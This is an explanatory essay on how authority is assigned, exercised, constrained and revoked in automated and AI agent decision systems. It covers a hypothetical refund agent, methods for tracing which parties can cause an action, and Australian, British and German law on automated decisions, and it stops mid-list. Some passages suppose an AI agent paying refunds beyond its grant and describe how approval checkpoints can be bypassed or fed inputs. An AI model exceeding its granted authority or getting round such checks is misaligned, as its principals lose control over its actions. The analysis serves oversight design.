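# How authority is assigned, exercised, constrained and revoked in autonomous decision systems

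## What authority means in an automated decision system

Governments and companies let software make decisions that affect other people, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, whether a customer gets a refund, or when a driverless car pulls over. A decision system is that software together with the people and rules around it. Some decision systems apply fixed rules. Others contain an AI agent, which is an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools such as a payment service or a customer database. In both cases, someone gave the system its authority, which is the right to make a decision or take an action. Lawyers, security engineers and scholars of public administration have studied how this right passes from one party to another, how far it extends and how it ends.

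In an invented but realistic example, an online shop uses an AI agent that may refund up to £200 per order and £5,000 per day until 31 March. The agent may also start other AI agents, called sub-agents, and pass them narrower tasks. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, includes a similar example of an AI agent that processes refund requests. The regulator holds a business responsible for its AI agent's conduct just as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent.

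The shop is the principal: the person or body on whose behalf a system acts and from whom its authority comes. The refund agent is the delegate, because it acts under authority received from a principal. A grant is the act or document that gives the authority, which can be a statute, a permit, a contract, an instruction or a login. The scope of a grant is everything it covers: the actions, the objects, the conditions and the period. Written out as a record, the shop's grant looks like this:

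| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who gives | The shop, through its customer service manager |
| Who receives | The refund agent |
| Which actions | Paying refunds; passing tasks to sub-agents |
| On what | Orders that customers placed with the shop |
| Under which conditions | At most £200 per order and £5,000 per day; no sub-agent receives more authority than the refund agent holds |
| Until when | 31 March |
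| Who may revoke | The customer service manager, at any time |

Several proposals for AI agents contain much the same fields. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a permission name the resource, the allowed operation, the limits on value, the expiry, whether the holder can pass it on, and any approval it requires. The list omits who gave the permission and who may revoke it, and the shop needs both. Without a record of the giver, nobody can check whether the manager had the power to allow £200 refunds. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) records the giver by putting the permission in a digital credential that the human owner issues and that only one named AI agent can use, for a set period.

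The refund agent can also grant authority. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a job. If the refund agent asks a sub-agent to look up a parcel's tracking number, it hands over a task and very little authority. If it lets the sub-agent pay refunds of up to £50, it sub-delegates part of the authority it received. The shop remains the principal, and the two grants form an authority chain, the sequence that links an action back to the original principal.

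Narrowing the scope at each such step is called attenuation. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, states the rule that a delegate may pass on everything it holds but never more. The paper is an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops standards for digital identity. Checking each grant separately is not enough to enforce this rule. Suppose the refund agent has a limit of £5,000 per day and gives the same limit to each of three sub-agents. No single grant is larger than the agent's own, but together the sub-agents could pay out £15,000 per day, so the daily limit has to apply to the group's combined payments.

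### Capability, autonomy and accuracy

Capability is what a system is technically able to do, whether or not it is permitted to do it. The shop's refund agent can delete customer accounts because its database login allows deletion, but nothing in its grant authorizes it to do so. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a property of the setting. Being able to give medication does not by itself entitle a robot to do so in a clinic, and clearance to work by itself in a warehouse does not extend to a care home. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) likewise leaves authority out of its formal definition of an AI agent, because it treats authority as a property of the agent's relationship with its principal. One therefore has to read the refund agent's grant to learn what it may do, because testing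 can reveal only what it is able to do.

Human employees usually understand the difference between what they can do and what they may do. An employee with keys to the stockroom, for example, knows that having them is not permission to use them at will. Bucci and Lu argue in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a companion draft from the same foundation, that software needs explicit controls to maintain this distinction. Without them, a system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

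Such controls capture the purpose of a grant less well than any other part of it. A £150 refund paid to get a good review from a customer would satisfy every line of the record above, even though the shop intended refunds for cases like a kettle that arrived broken. Bucci and colleagues observe that credentials encode what a delegate may do but not why. One could add a line for purpose to the record, but a payment service can compare £150 with £200 far more easily than it can judge a motive.

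"Capability" and "authority" need care because their meanings vary in this field. Security engineers often use "capability" for a token that conveys a right, which is nearly the reverse of the ordinary meaning, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* does the same. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses "authority" for effective power, legitimate or not. In this sense, the refund agent might well have authority to delete accounts. The paper is concerned with who could bring about an action, a separate question from who had the right to do so.

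*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI agent's authority, meaning which decisions it is permitted to make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. The shop could keep the £200 limit but require an employee to confirm each refund, which would reduce the refund agent's autonomy without changing the permitted amounts. It could also let the agent issue £5 vouchers without supervision, giving it high autonomy but very little authority.

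More autonomy does not necessarily make a system better. Trumpler and colleagues measured autonomy in a simulated beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which the firms along a supply chain order stock from one another, and found a weak overall link between autonomy and cost. Firms near the source of supply did better with more autonomous AI agents, while firms near the customer did worse. This is only one simulation, but it is useful here mainly because it shows that autonomy can vary on its own and should be measured separately.

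Some writers do not separate authority from autonomy. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help to run online services, ranks authority on five levels according to what a system does "without a new human decision". On that scale, requiring an employee to confirm each refund would lower the refund agent's authority. This is partly right, because an approval requirement is a condition and conditions belong to the scope of authority, so a shop that adds one changes the grant as well as the working routine. The distinction is still useful because autonomy can change while the grant stays the same. If the employee starts to confirm refunds without reading them, the refund agent becomes more autonomous even though nobody has given it more authority.

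A correct decision can be unauthorised, and an authorised one can be wrong, as Bucci and Lu note. A customer returns a faulty coat that cost £240, and the refund agent pays her the full amount. The law entitles her to the money, but the payment exceeds the agent's £200 limit. The agent then pays £180 to another customer for an order that no rule entitles him to return, which is within its limit but wrong. A test that only compares refunds with what customers were owed would catch the second error and miss the first. The limit restricts the agent and does not reduce what the shop owes the first customer under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, so the agent should have handed her case to a person.

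### Advising and acting

Under Bucci and Lu's definition, a system exercises authority only when it performs an operation that commits resources or changes the state of its environment. A system that only analyses or recommends can influence a decision without exercising authority. If the refund agent writes "refund £80, the photo shows a cracked lid" and an employee presses the button, the employee has exercised the authority. The agent would exercise it by calling the payment service itself. The report is an early draft that has not been ratified, so its definitions are still proposals.

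The test works well for payments but is harder to apply to refusals. When the refund agent turns a customer down, no money moves, but if it also closes her case, it has changed the shop's records and left her worse off. By the draft's test, that is an exercise of authority. The shop's grant of authority mentions only paying refunds, and a careful shop would add a line on refusing them.

Most systems in published research on running online services are still advisory. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, classifying each by what it did in its developers' evaluation rather than what they hoped it would do later. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated faults by choosing their own queries but could change nothing, and two could make changes within tight limits. The six investigators illustrate how capability can grow without authority, since choosing queries takes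 more skill than summarising a report but confers no power to alter anything. Conversely, a simple controller may have authority to carry out one recovery action but no ability to diagnose a fault. The audit covers only research systems in one field, so it is weak evidence of how much power companies in general give their AI agents.

Trumpler and colleagues count interpreting and ranking information as a form of delegated authority, because they argue that whoever sorts the cases already shapes what happens to them. Bucci and Lu describe systems that filter and prioritise decisions "without formally making them", but also warn that reviewers tend to question automated recommendations less. The disagreement is about whether to call this influence authority. Bucci and Lu's distinction has the advantage that an engineer can check it by asking whether the software had the means to change anything,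 but it misses offices where a recommendation works as the decision because staff approve whatever the screen shows.

### Four stages

Authority in a decision system is assigned, exercised, constrained and revoked. To see what each involves, suppose that on 14 March a refund agent wrongly refunds £260 on one order.

The validity of an assignment depends on who granted the authority and whether they had the right to grant it. Bucci and Lu start from the premise that an automated system exercises only authority it received from someone who held it through a role, a contract or a statute, or who had received it from someone else. The customer service manager signed the refund agent's grant. If the shop's rules let the manager approve refunds only up to £150, the grant was defective from the first day, and so were the £200 refunds, even though they looked valid.

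Exercise concerns whether the delegate used its power within the terms of the grant. Here the delegate exceeded those terms by £60. The shop can establish this only if its records link the payment to a particular grant. A ledger that shows £260 leaving the account does not show who authorised the payment or whether that authority still held at the time, which Bucci and colleagues regard as decisive.

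Constraint is about what would have stopped a breach. If the £200 limit existed only as a sentence in the refund agent's instructions, nothing outside the AI model would have stopped a larger refund. The *Threat Model* draft states, "Authorization without enforcement is advisory." A payment service that rejects larger amounts would have been an enforcement point, the place in a system that allows or blocks an action just before it takes effect.

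Revocation concerns who can end the authority and how fast. The manager may end the refund agent's authority at any time, but the right to revoke does not by itself stop payments. If the manager first sees the ledger on Monday, the agent could have issued refunds all weekend. Revocation differs from an override, which is a person's power to replace one of the system's decisions with another. Reversing the £260 refund would be an override, and the agent would still have the authority to issue the next one.

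These stages overlap in practice. The £200 limit is part of the grant, and it becomes a working constraint once the payment service checks it. Exercising the authority uses it up, so after 25 refunds of £200 the refund agent has none left until the next day. The expiry date of 31 March is a revocation arranged in advance. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* provides for a delegation to lapse at a set time and for the owner to withdraw it sooner if the AI agent misbehaves. Bucci and colleagues call a delegation without a defined end a standing grant, and warn that such grants accumulate and outlast the reasons for them. They think an expiry date only limits the damage, because authority should end when its justification does. If the shop stopped selling online on 10 March, the refund agent's login would keep working for three weeks unless someone cancelled it.

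Someone may have to answer for a failure at any of these stages. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

For Bovens, accountability requires that the actor could face consequences, even if the forum never imposes them. Publishing information is not enough if no particular forum examines it. The forum does not have to be the principal. The shop can call its manager to account for the £260, and the Competition and Markets Authority, which gave the refund agent no authority, can call the shop to account if the refunds break consumer law, and may fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Bovens's actors are people and organisations, so the shop has to give the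 explanation, though the refund agent's logs may help.

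## Methods for tracing who can make an action happen

The shop has to know who could have caused a wrong refund before it can hold anyone responsible. A workflow diagram rarely shows this, because it covers the intended route and leaves out whoever can reset a password, change a limit or install an update. In 2026 researchers published at least five methods for tracing authority from its source to an action. One starts from the powers that people and components hold over an action, and the others start from a statute, an organisation's actual habits, a record of decisions or a chain of contracts.

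### The smallest groups that can act

Wu and colleagues offer the most exact of the five methods. The analyst picks one concrete action, such as a £900 refund on a particular order, and identifies the moment it takes effect, in this case when the payment service sends the money. The analyst then sorts the powers that bear on this action into nine types. One person can hold powers of several types.

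Suppose the shop's AI agent can still refund only £200 by itself, but may request a larger refund if a finance approver confirms it.

| Type of authority | What its holder can do | Who holds it for the £900 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Submit a request | The AI agent |
| Authorization | Settle whether the rules permit a request, forbid it or permit it on a condition | The customer service manager, whose grant makes refunds above £200 conditional on approval |
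| Approval | Say yes to this particular request | The finance approver |
| Command | Turn the request into an instruction for the system that will carry it out | The AI agent, which calls the payment service |
| Policy decision | Apply the current rules to the case | The payment service, which compares £900 with the limit and looks for an approval |
| Policy update | Change the rules for later decisions | An administrator, who can raise the £200 limit |
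| Veto | Block the action along a particular route | The payment service; the approver too, but only on the route that needs approval |
| Execution | Cause the action, alone or with others | The analyst has to work this out |
| Evidence | Produce, vouch for, keep or suppress records, or decide which record is official | The payment service, which writes the ledger |

A group has execution authority over an action if it can make the action happen without a decision from anyone outside the group, whether or not it is permitted to. Its everyday powers count, as does any power to update software, recover credentials, override or disable a check, or reach the payment service another way.

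Each member of a group is a party, which Wu and colleagues call a trust domain. A trust domain contains everything under the same effective control, for instance because one administrator maintains it. It can include programs on separate machines, and a single machine can contain two domains if different people control its parts.

The analyst next writes out every route to the action, with all the steps it requires. If either of two steps would be enough, the analyst counts two routes. For a route *w*, Req(*w*) is the set of parties the route needs. A group *X* has execution authority exactly when Req(*w*) ⊆ *X* for at least one feasible route *w*, meaning that the group includes everyone the route needs. To find the smallest sufficient groups, the analyst lists Req(*w*) for every route and removes any set that contains all of another listed set plus at least one other party.

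The £900 refund has two routes:

- On the normal route, the AI agent requests the refund, the approver confirms it and the payment service pays. Req = {AI agent, finance approver, payment service}.
- On the limit route, the administrator raises the limit to £900, after which the AI agent's request needs no approval. Req = {AI agent, administrator, payment service}.

Neither set contains the other, so both are smallest sufficient groups. Because the approver belongs to only one of them, approval is not indispensable, even though the shop's procedure requires it for every refund above £200.

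Now suppose the administrator also runs the payment service, so the two count as one party. The normal route needs the AI agent, the approver and the administrator, while the limit route needs only the AI agent and the administrator. The analyst strikes out the larger set, which leaves two parties and removes the approver from the answer. This result assumes that the payment service pays only when the AI agent sends an instruction. If the administrator can enter a payment by hand, the administrator alone can make the payment happen.

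The shop could fix this by requiring the approver to confirm changes to the limit as well. Every route the analyst has listed would then require the approver's consent.

Counting approvers is no substitute for this tracing. In one of the constructed cases that Wu and colleagues use to demonstrate the method, a company requires two of three people to approve a payment. If a single helpdesk can recover the credentials of all three, it can supply both approvals, so the rule adds only one party to those needed for the payment. In another case, an AI agent, a policy service, a payment interface and a ledger are under shared administration, so they form one party that can both authorise and make a transfer.

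A checkpoint can also be weak in ways that the smallest groups do not show, so the analyst asks whether a group could change the checkpoint's rule, supply everything it needs to accept, switch it off or bypass it. Supplying the inputs is the easiest to overlook. If the shop replaced its approver with a script that accepts any refund with a ticket number, and the AI agent could create ticket numbers, the agent could get any refund accepted even though nobody could edit or bypass the script.

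The power to make a payment is separate from the power to shape the record of it afterwards, so records need their own test. Wu and colleagues ask whether a group that can act could also suppress every contrary record and decide alone which version is official. A system that writes its own log does not fail this test if someone else keeps an independent copy.

The three authors work for Havenlon, a security company in Chengdu that funded the research, and their longest case is the company's own protocol for producing digital signatures. Producing a signature normally requires five parties: the computer that sends the request, a user who signs it, an online service that also signs it, a component called the Arbiter that checks both signatures, and a secure chip. The researchers found that the requesting computer can replace the certificates the Arbiter uses to check those signatures. If it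 installs certificates for its own keys, it can supply both signatures itself, so only the computer, the Arbiter and the chip are needed. The Arbiter still checks every request, and the computer still cannot produce the final signature alone.

This result counts against the company's own design, which makes it more believable than a finding of no problems would have been. But outsiders cannot inspect the source code, and the authors do not claim that anyone has reproduced the analysis. They also assumed that separate parties control the components and left open whether someone could bypass the Arbiter in a device customers use.

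### From the statute to the decision

The smallest groups show who could act but not who had the right to, a serious omission for a public authority, whose officials need a legal basis for what they do. *Execution‑Time Authority in AI‑Enabled Administration* (McGuinness, 2026) traces authority from the purpose a legislature set, through the delegation that lets someone act on it and the reasoning built into the software, to execution, when the system deals with a case. An analyst looks for the point where the power in use departs from the purpose of the law. "Execution-time authority" is the power the system exercises at execution, which can exceed the power the law gave.

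McGuinness also separates delegation drift from performance drift. Performance drift presumably means that a system gets worse at its task, and delegation drift that it comes to decide more than anyone delegated to it. A benefits system could become more accurate every year while taking over judgements that the statute left to officials, and staff who monitored only its error rate would see an improvement.

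In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, tax officials wrongly treated roughly 26,000 benefit recipients as deliberate fraudsters from 2012 to 2018, and often ordered them to repay tens of thousands of euros. According to BTW Media, the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory uses of nationality, including as an indicator in risk classification. BTW Media also stresses that selecting a case was not the same as deciding it. McGuinness attributes the outcome to implicit delegation, reasoning embedded in the system and oversight that existed only in name, which together produced more authority at the moment of execution than the statute allowed.

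In Wu and colleagues' terms, selecting a file for investigation would be little more than a power of proposal, because an official could still drop the case. An analyst who stopped there would correctly name the officials as the people who could act, but would miss how much of the outcome the selection may already have determined. McGuinness's model is better at showing that influence.

An analyst who measures a system against the purpose of the law, though, will not detect harm that the law itself requires. This limitation matters in the Dutch case, where BTW Media reports that a later parliamentary inquiry found failures in the legislature and the judiciary as well as the executive. The model was also applied to that case after the problem was known, so the case is weak evidence that the model would have located the problem in time.

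### Authority on paper and in practice

Oversight exists in name only when an organisation's documents assign authority that people don't exercise in practice. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes a way to measure this gap. It describes each authority relation by six elements: who acts, what they do, what they do it to, the context in which this holds, the chain of reasons that justifies it, and a score called the DNA-Coefficient, which expresses how far the organisation's documented authority differs from the authority people actually exercise there.

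Shariff wants these elements to agree across five descriptions of the same organisation: its people's real standing and influence, its business vocabulary, its written processes, the permissions in its software, and the world outside. Different teams maintain these descriptions, so they can easily stop matching. The shop's written procedure might set a limit of £200 while the payment service still has a higher limit that someone entered for a sale. Staff might count a voucher as a refund when the software does not. Shariff argues that human judgement used to compensate for such mismatches, and that using an AI agent removes that judgement. This seems right for a case like the leftover sale limit, which an experienced cashier would probably query.

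An analyst would estimate the score by comparing decision logs with the documented rules, mapping who influences whom, and questioning staff in a structured way. Another instrument covers who controls an AI agent's objectives and permissions, because Shariff expects organisational power to move to those people. The business, technical and governance functions would each have to confirm a score before anyone relied on it.

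The comparison could suggest that a necessary party is not really making the decision, which the smallest groups would not show. If the finance approver has confirmed every request within seconds, the AI agent may be deciding in practice, even though the approver is still a necessary party on the normal route. The log alone would not prove this, since an approver who receives only sound requests would also approve them all. Someone would have to look at how the approver handled bad requests.

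Shariff has planned a pilot but not yet run it, so nobody knows what score should worry a company. The framework also attaches only one object to each relation, and Shariff concedes that it cannot yet represent an obligation with several steps, such as a refund that is complete only after a courier has collected the faulty kettle.

Some field evidence suggests that systems can gain authority without anyone explicitly deciding to grant it. *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (Buiting, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, reports a case study of the IT services company CGI. The company had responsible AI principles, a risk matrix and guidance for each project phase. Staff found these useful but said they did not settle what a particular system should be allowed to do or when it should hand a case to a person. Developers often answered these questions through design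 choices and settings, which Buiting calls implicit delegation. Oversight also weakened after launch. One interviewee felt that people were only "standing outside watching the loop" and no longer took part in the system's work.

Buiting proposes the Delegation Governance Architecture. An organisation first specifies the limits of the authority it could give a system, then decides how much of that authority to delegate, sets up monitoring and enforcement, and reviews the result over time. It records these decisions and their later versions in one document, the Delegation Decision Artefact.

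The architecture's most useful idea for tracing is to distinguish changes that preserve an agent's authority from changes that alter it. The shop can improve the wording of the refund agent's emails without changing the agent's authority. But if the shop connects the agent to a tool for issuing gift cards, or raises the threshold above which the agent must consult a person, the authority changes and someone should approve it again. Without that distinction, a series of small upgrades can leave the agent with powers that nobody decided to give it.

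A record of decisions can still omit a power that no one consciously granted, such as the administrator's ability to get a £900 refund through by raising the limit. The evidence for the architecture is also thin. Buiting applied it on paper to one deployment from the literature, collected six questionnaire responses from practitioners, and compared it with CGI's existing organisation. Buiting concludes that the structure is coherent but depends on arrangements that companies often have only in part, and leaves interactions between several AI agents to future research.

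### Chains of AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus mainly on interacting AI agents. Suppose the refund agent asks a sub-agent to assess a photo of a broken kettle, and the sub-agent passes the photo to an outside image service. The refund agent has no contract with that service and may be unable to inspect it. Under their proposal, the sub-agent checks the service's work and sends the refund agent a signed report on it, along with its own result. The refund agent then verifies the sub-agent's work and whether the sub-agent checked the image service properly.

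This produces a chain of signed statements about who passed which task to whom. Its value depends on how well each link is checked, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify how intermediaries monitor others. For long chains, they also propose "liability firebreaks", points where an AI agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for an updated transfer of authority. The shop would then not have to follow every chain to its end.

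Signed reports record only who performed each task. If the administrator raised the refund limit but performed none of the tasks, every statement in the chain could be true and correctly signed without mentioning the administrator. An analyst who relied on the chain would miss the administrator's power to raise the limit, which made the £900 refund possible.

The proposal was presented without a trial, and in February 2026 the common technical standards lacked features it needs. A2A, a Google protocol through which AI agents pass tasks to one another, had no standard place for a chain of signatures. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools, gave a caller full use of a tool, with no built-in way to grant narrower access. In a system that uses these standards without extensions, an analyst has to reconstruct the chain from ordinary logs.

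### How far to trust a trace

The methods need different inputs and produce different kinds of answer. None of them has much of a record on systems in use.

| Method | What the analyst puts in | What comes out | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One action, the known powers over it and who controls each | The smallest groups that can cause the action; weak checkpoints | Five constructed cases; source code and design documents from the authors' own company |
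| McGuinness | The statute, the delegations and the reasoning built into the software | Places where authority departs from the law's purpose | One past scandal |
| Shariff | Documents, decision logs, maps of influence and answers from staff | A score for the gap between paper and practice | None; a pilot is planned |
| Buiting | A deployment and the organisation's rules and roles | A versioned record of what the system may do and when to review it | One exercise on paper; six questionnaire responses |
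| Tomašev and colleagues | Contracts and signed reports along a chain | A record of who passed which task to whom | None |

All five methods depend on what the analyst knows to look for. Wu and colleagues admit that a hidden maintenance account or recovery procedure can overturn their results. Their definition implies that finding another route can add a sufficient group or reveal a smaller one, but can never remove a group's ability to act. A trace that shows no way around a control therefore deserves more suspicion than one that shows a way. If the listed facts are right, discovering an old emergency login could overturn the finding that approval is indispensable, but not the finding that the administrator and the AI agent can together pay £900.

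Mistakes about who controls what can also make a system look safer than it is. If two parties treated as separate share an administrator, fewer independent parties are needed to make the action happen than the trace indicates. Listing powers that nobody has can make a sound system look weak. The method identifies which parties could act together but doesn't estimate how likely they are to do so, so a small group is not necessarily a likely culprit.

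Traces also go out of date because a grant may stop being valid before the system uses it, as Bucci and colleagues warn. If the administrator changed the payment service in February, the shop can learn little from a January trace about a refund in March.

The time required is also unknown, because Wu and colleagues did not record how long their constructed cases took. In a fair trial, two analysts would trace the same live system separately and compare their lists, and security testers would then look for routes that both had missed.

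### A combined procedure

The methods overlap enough to combine, with each covering something that another leaves out. For the £900 refund, an analyst could proceed as follows.

1. Choose one action and the exact moment it takes effect. If the system also closes the customer's case, trace that as a separate action. Start with actions that are hard to undo.
2. Find the source of the authority, such as a statute, a contract or a manager's decision. Write down its purpose and its limits.
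3. Follow the grants from that source to the system. Note who gave each one, what it covers and when it ends. Where there is no document, record the setting or design choice that gave the power in practice.
4. List everyone who can propose, permit, approve, command, block or carry out the action, or change the rules for it. Ask specifically about password resets, software updates, emergency accounts, test tools and suppliers with remote access. Include anyone who selects or ranks the cases that others decide.
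5. Treat people and components under common control as one party. If it is unclear whether two parties are independent, work through both possibilities.
6. Write out every route to the action and the parties it needs, then strike out any group that contains a smaller sufficient one. For each approval or limit, ask who could change it, satisfy it alone, switch it off or avoid it.
7. Compare the result with the source from step 2. The shop would find here that its administrator can replace the approver, and would have to decide whether it ever intended that.
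8. Compare the result with what people do, using logs and interviews. Check how often the approver refuses a request and what happens when a bad one arrives.
9. Test each grant on the route against the five failures that Bucci and colleagues list: authority that nobody has properly bounded, attested, enforced, authenticated or interpreted. Find out who could delete or rewrite the records.
10. Date the trace, list what remains unknown and name a person who must reopen it after a relevant change, such as a new tool, a higher limit, a different supplier or an amended law.

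## How a statute lets a machine decide

The shop can let an AI agent pay refunds because the money is its own and no law forbids it. A public body, by contrast, can demand a tax or stop a benefit only if a statute gives it the power, and the statute usually gives that power to a named office-holder, such as a minister or a commissioner. If someone else makes the decision, a court may set it aside even when the outcome was right.

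In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that a decision a responsible official makes for a minister is, in law, the minister's own. A wartime regulation let the Commissioners of Works requisition property, and an assistant secretary in their ministry signed the notice that took over Carltona's food factory. The company objected that the commissioners had never considered the matter themselves. Lord Greene answered that ministers have too many functions to perform personally, so Parliament must expect responsible officials to act for them. The minister answers to Parliament for the official's decision, and also for leaving an important matter to someone too junior.

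This reasoning does not carry over easily to software. A program holds no post and has no seniority, and a minister cannot discipline it. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, states in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation.

### What counts as a decision

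Judges have disagreed about whether something a computer produces without human thought is a decision. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a Mr Pintarich, who owed more than A$1 million in tax and interest. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. An official had entered details into a system that generated the letter from a template, and had not read it before it went out. Pintarich paid the lump sum. The tax office then told him that he still owed the interest, because nobody had decided to waive it.

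In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never considered waiving the interest, so the letter did not express a decision to waive it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology because software can now do some or all of the deciding without human thought. He also objected to letting an agency disown a letter that looked to its recipient exactly like a decision.

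Under the majority's test, when a program decides a case alone, the person affected may have no decision to rely on, and perhaps none to appeal against, because no official formed a view. A statute can solve this by declaring that the program's output counts as the decision of a named office-holder.

### The parts of an authorising provision

OPC's guidance, last updated on 5 March 2026, describes what such a provision should contain. It is a starting point for officials who want a bill drafted, and OPC does not present it as official policy. Five months later, Parliament passed amendments to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) that contain every element the guidance describes. The scheme funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disability. The National Disability Insurance Agency runs it and pays out more than A$50 billion a year. The statute gives many of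 the powers to the agency's chief executive officer (CEO). Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which the responsible minister circulated, explains each provision.

Section 59B expressly allows the CEO to arrange, in writing, for computer programs to take "administrative action" under the CEO's oversight. That term covers making or refusing to make a decision, making part of one, and related steps such as sending a notice. A program that only performs calculations or recommends an outcome to an official would not generally need this authority, nor would a provision that takes effect without anyone making a decision.

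The provision then has to set out which decisions the system may make. Section 59C lists four sections of the NDIS statute, on payments, claims, maximum prices and the contents of older support plans. Listing whole sections can give more authority than the government says it wants. The memorandum gives a narrow reason for including section 33, on support plans: a program could sort supports into consistent groups. But the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, describes the bill as allowing automated decisions about approving those plans.

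A human must also be responsible. OPC's guidance calls for a natural person, nominated by position or title, usually the minister or someone senior in the agency. Somewhat confusingly, it adds that the nominee may be the agency itself if the agency is a separate legal person. The NDIS law names the CEO.

The next clause deals with the problem in *Pintarich* by attributing the system's decision to a person. OPC explains that, under a typical provision, a decision made by the system "is taken to be made by the nominated person". Under section 59B(5), whatever the program does counts for all purposes as the CEO's own action. A participant who could have appealed against a refusal by the CEO can therefore appeal against one by the program, and the agency cannot reply that nobody decided. The clause is a legal fiction that settles whose decision it was, but not whether that person could really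 answer for it.

On publication, OPC says little beyond expecting "transparency requirements and safeguards", and refers officials to the Attorney-General's Department for the details. The NDIS law has several such requirements:

- The CEO must publish a statement on the agency's website that lists the provisions under which programs act.
- If the law already requires the agency to notify someone of an action, the notice must tell them that a program took it. The law does not create a right to a notice where none existed.
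- The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that the CEO found to be wrong, and the kinds that the CEO replaced.

Finally, if the CEO is satisfied that an automated action is not "correct or preferable", the CEO may substitute another decision, which is an override in the sense used here. The new decision can take effect from the date of the old one but no earlier, so a claim the program wrongly rejected in May can be approved from May. OPC warns drafters to work out how substitution fits with ordinary appeals. Under the NDIS statute, for instance, nobody may review a decision they were involved in making, and the law treats the CEO as having made all of the program's decisions. Section 59B(6) lifts that bar so that the CEO can still review them personally.

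### Britain and Germany

Britain has had a much shorter provision for over a quarter of a century. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets the Secretary of State's decisions under the listed benefit laws be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The officer is responsible for running the computer, which is not quite the same as being responsible for each decision. The section does not separate calculations from judgements, and it does not require a public statement or a notice that a computer decided. Claimants who think a decision is wrong rely on the ordinary powers to revise it and on appeals.

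Germany's general rule is stricter. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, and a margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague legal term fits the facts. If a law allowed it, a program could therefore charge a fee that depends only on a vehicle's weight, but it could not decide whether to waive the fee because of the owner's financial hardship. Since section 35a is an ordinary statute, the federal legislature can make exceptions to it in other statutes. Data protection law sets separate limits on automated decisions in both countries.

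### The dispute over automated discretion

The Australian government's NDIS bill, introduced on 14 May 2026, went further than the German rule allows. Section 59B(4) expressly let programs take actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, told a Senate committee in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that they knew of no precedent for this in Australian law.

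They illustrate the difference with two imaginary benefits. One is payable to everyone whom a database lists as a citizen, and a program can check the list as well as a person can. The other is payable to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, and somebody has to judge how likely that is in each case. Simple programs apply fixed categories and miss unusual circumstances. They argue that systems using more sophisticated AI rely on patterns in data and rarely weigh one person's situation with much nuance. That claim could quickly become outdated, but their legal argument doesn't depend on it. They argue that a legislature grants discretion so that someone can depart from the usual outcome when that outcome would be unjust, and that an official who always follows a formula is no longer exercising discretion.

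The government's first argument is that the agency could not process its more than 660,000 claims a day by hand. Many of the checks are simple, but the statute words them as matters of opinion. Section 45A forbids paying a claim unless the CEO is "satisfied" that the right person made it, in the right form and on time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so without section 59B(4) a program might lack authority to reject a form with an empty box.

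The government also argued that the bill would keep real judgement with people. Before a program may take any evaluative action, the CEO must make a "standard operating procedure instrument", which lists particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow when they are present. The CEO must be satisfied that the circumstances are objective enough for a program to detect, and that the outcomes match how the CEO might decide. All other cases go to a person. The Parliament of Australia memorandum gives the example of a low-value claim for assistive technology. A program could approve the claim if the item costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and is consistent with the person's plan. If any of these conditions isn't met, a person looks at the claim.

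This answers much of the objection, because a program that follows such an instrument handles only the cases in which the CEO has already decided the answer. But it moves the judgement into the drafting of the instrument, where mistakes affect everyone. For example, the same law cut the deadline for claims from two years to 90 days, and the Parliamentary Library notes that the agency may accept a late claim only in exceptional circumstances. A program can check whether 90 days have passed, but it cannot judge whether three months in hospital were exceptional. An instrument that sent every late claim to a person would preserve the exception, which automatic rejection would abolish. OPC lists this danger, a system that restricts a discretionary power by applying fixed criteria inflexibly, among the things that Senate committees look for.

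Parliament has limited control over which of these the CEO writes, because it can disallow the minister's regulations but not the CEO's instrument. Brennan and colleagues therefore wanted the statute itself to specify which objective steps a program may take. They would have allowed automated discretion only when it clearly benefits the person, and noted that all the government's examples at the time involved rejecting claims. The assistive technology example in the revised memorandum, however, is an approval.

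They had three further objections:

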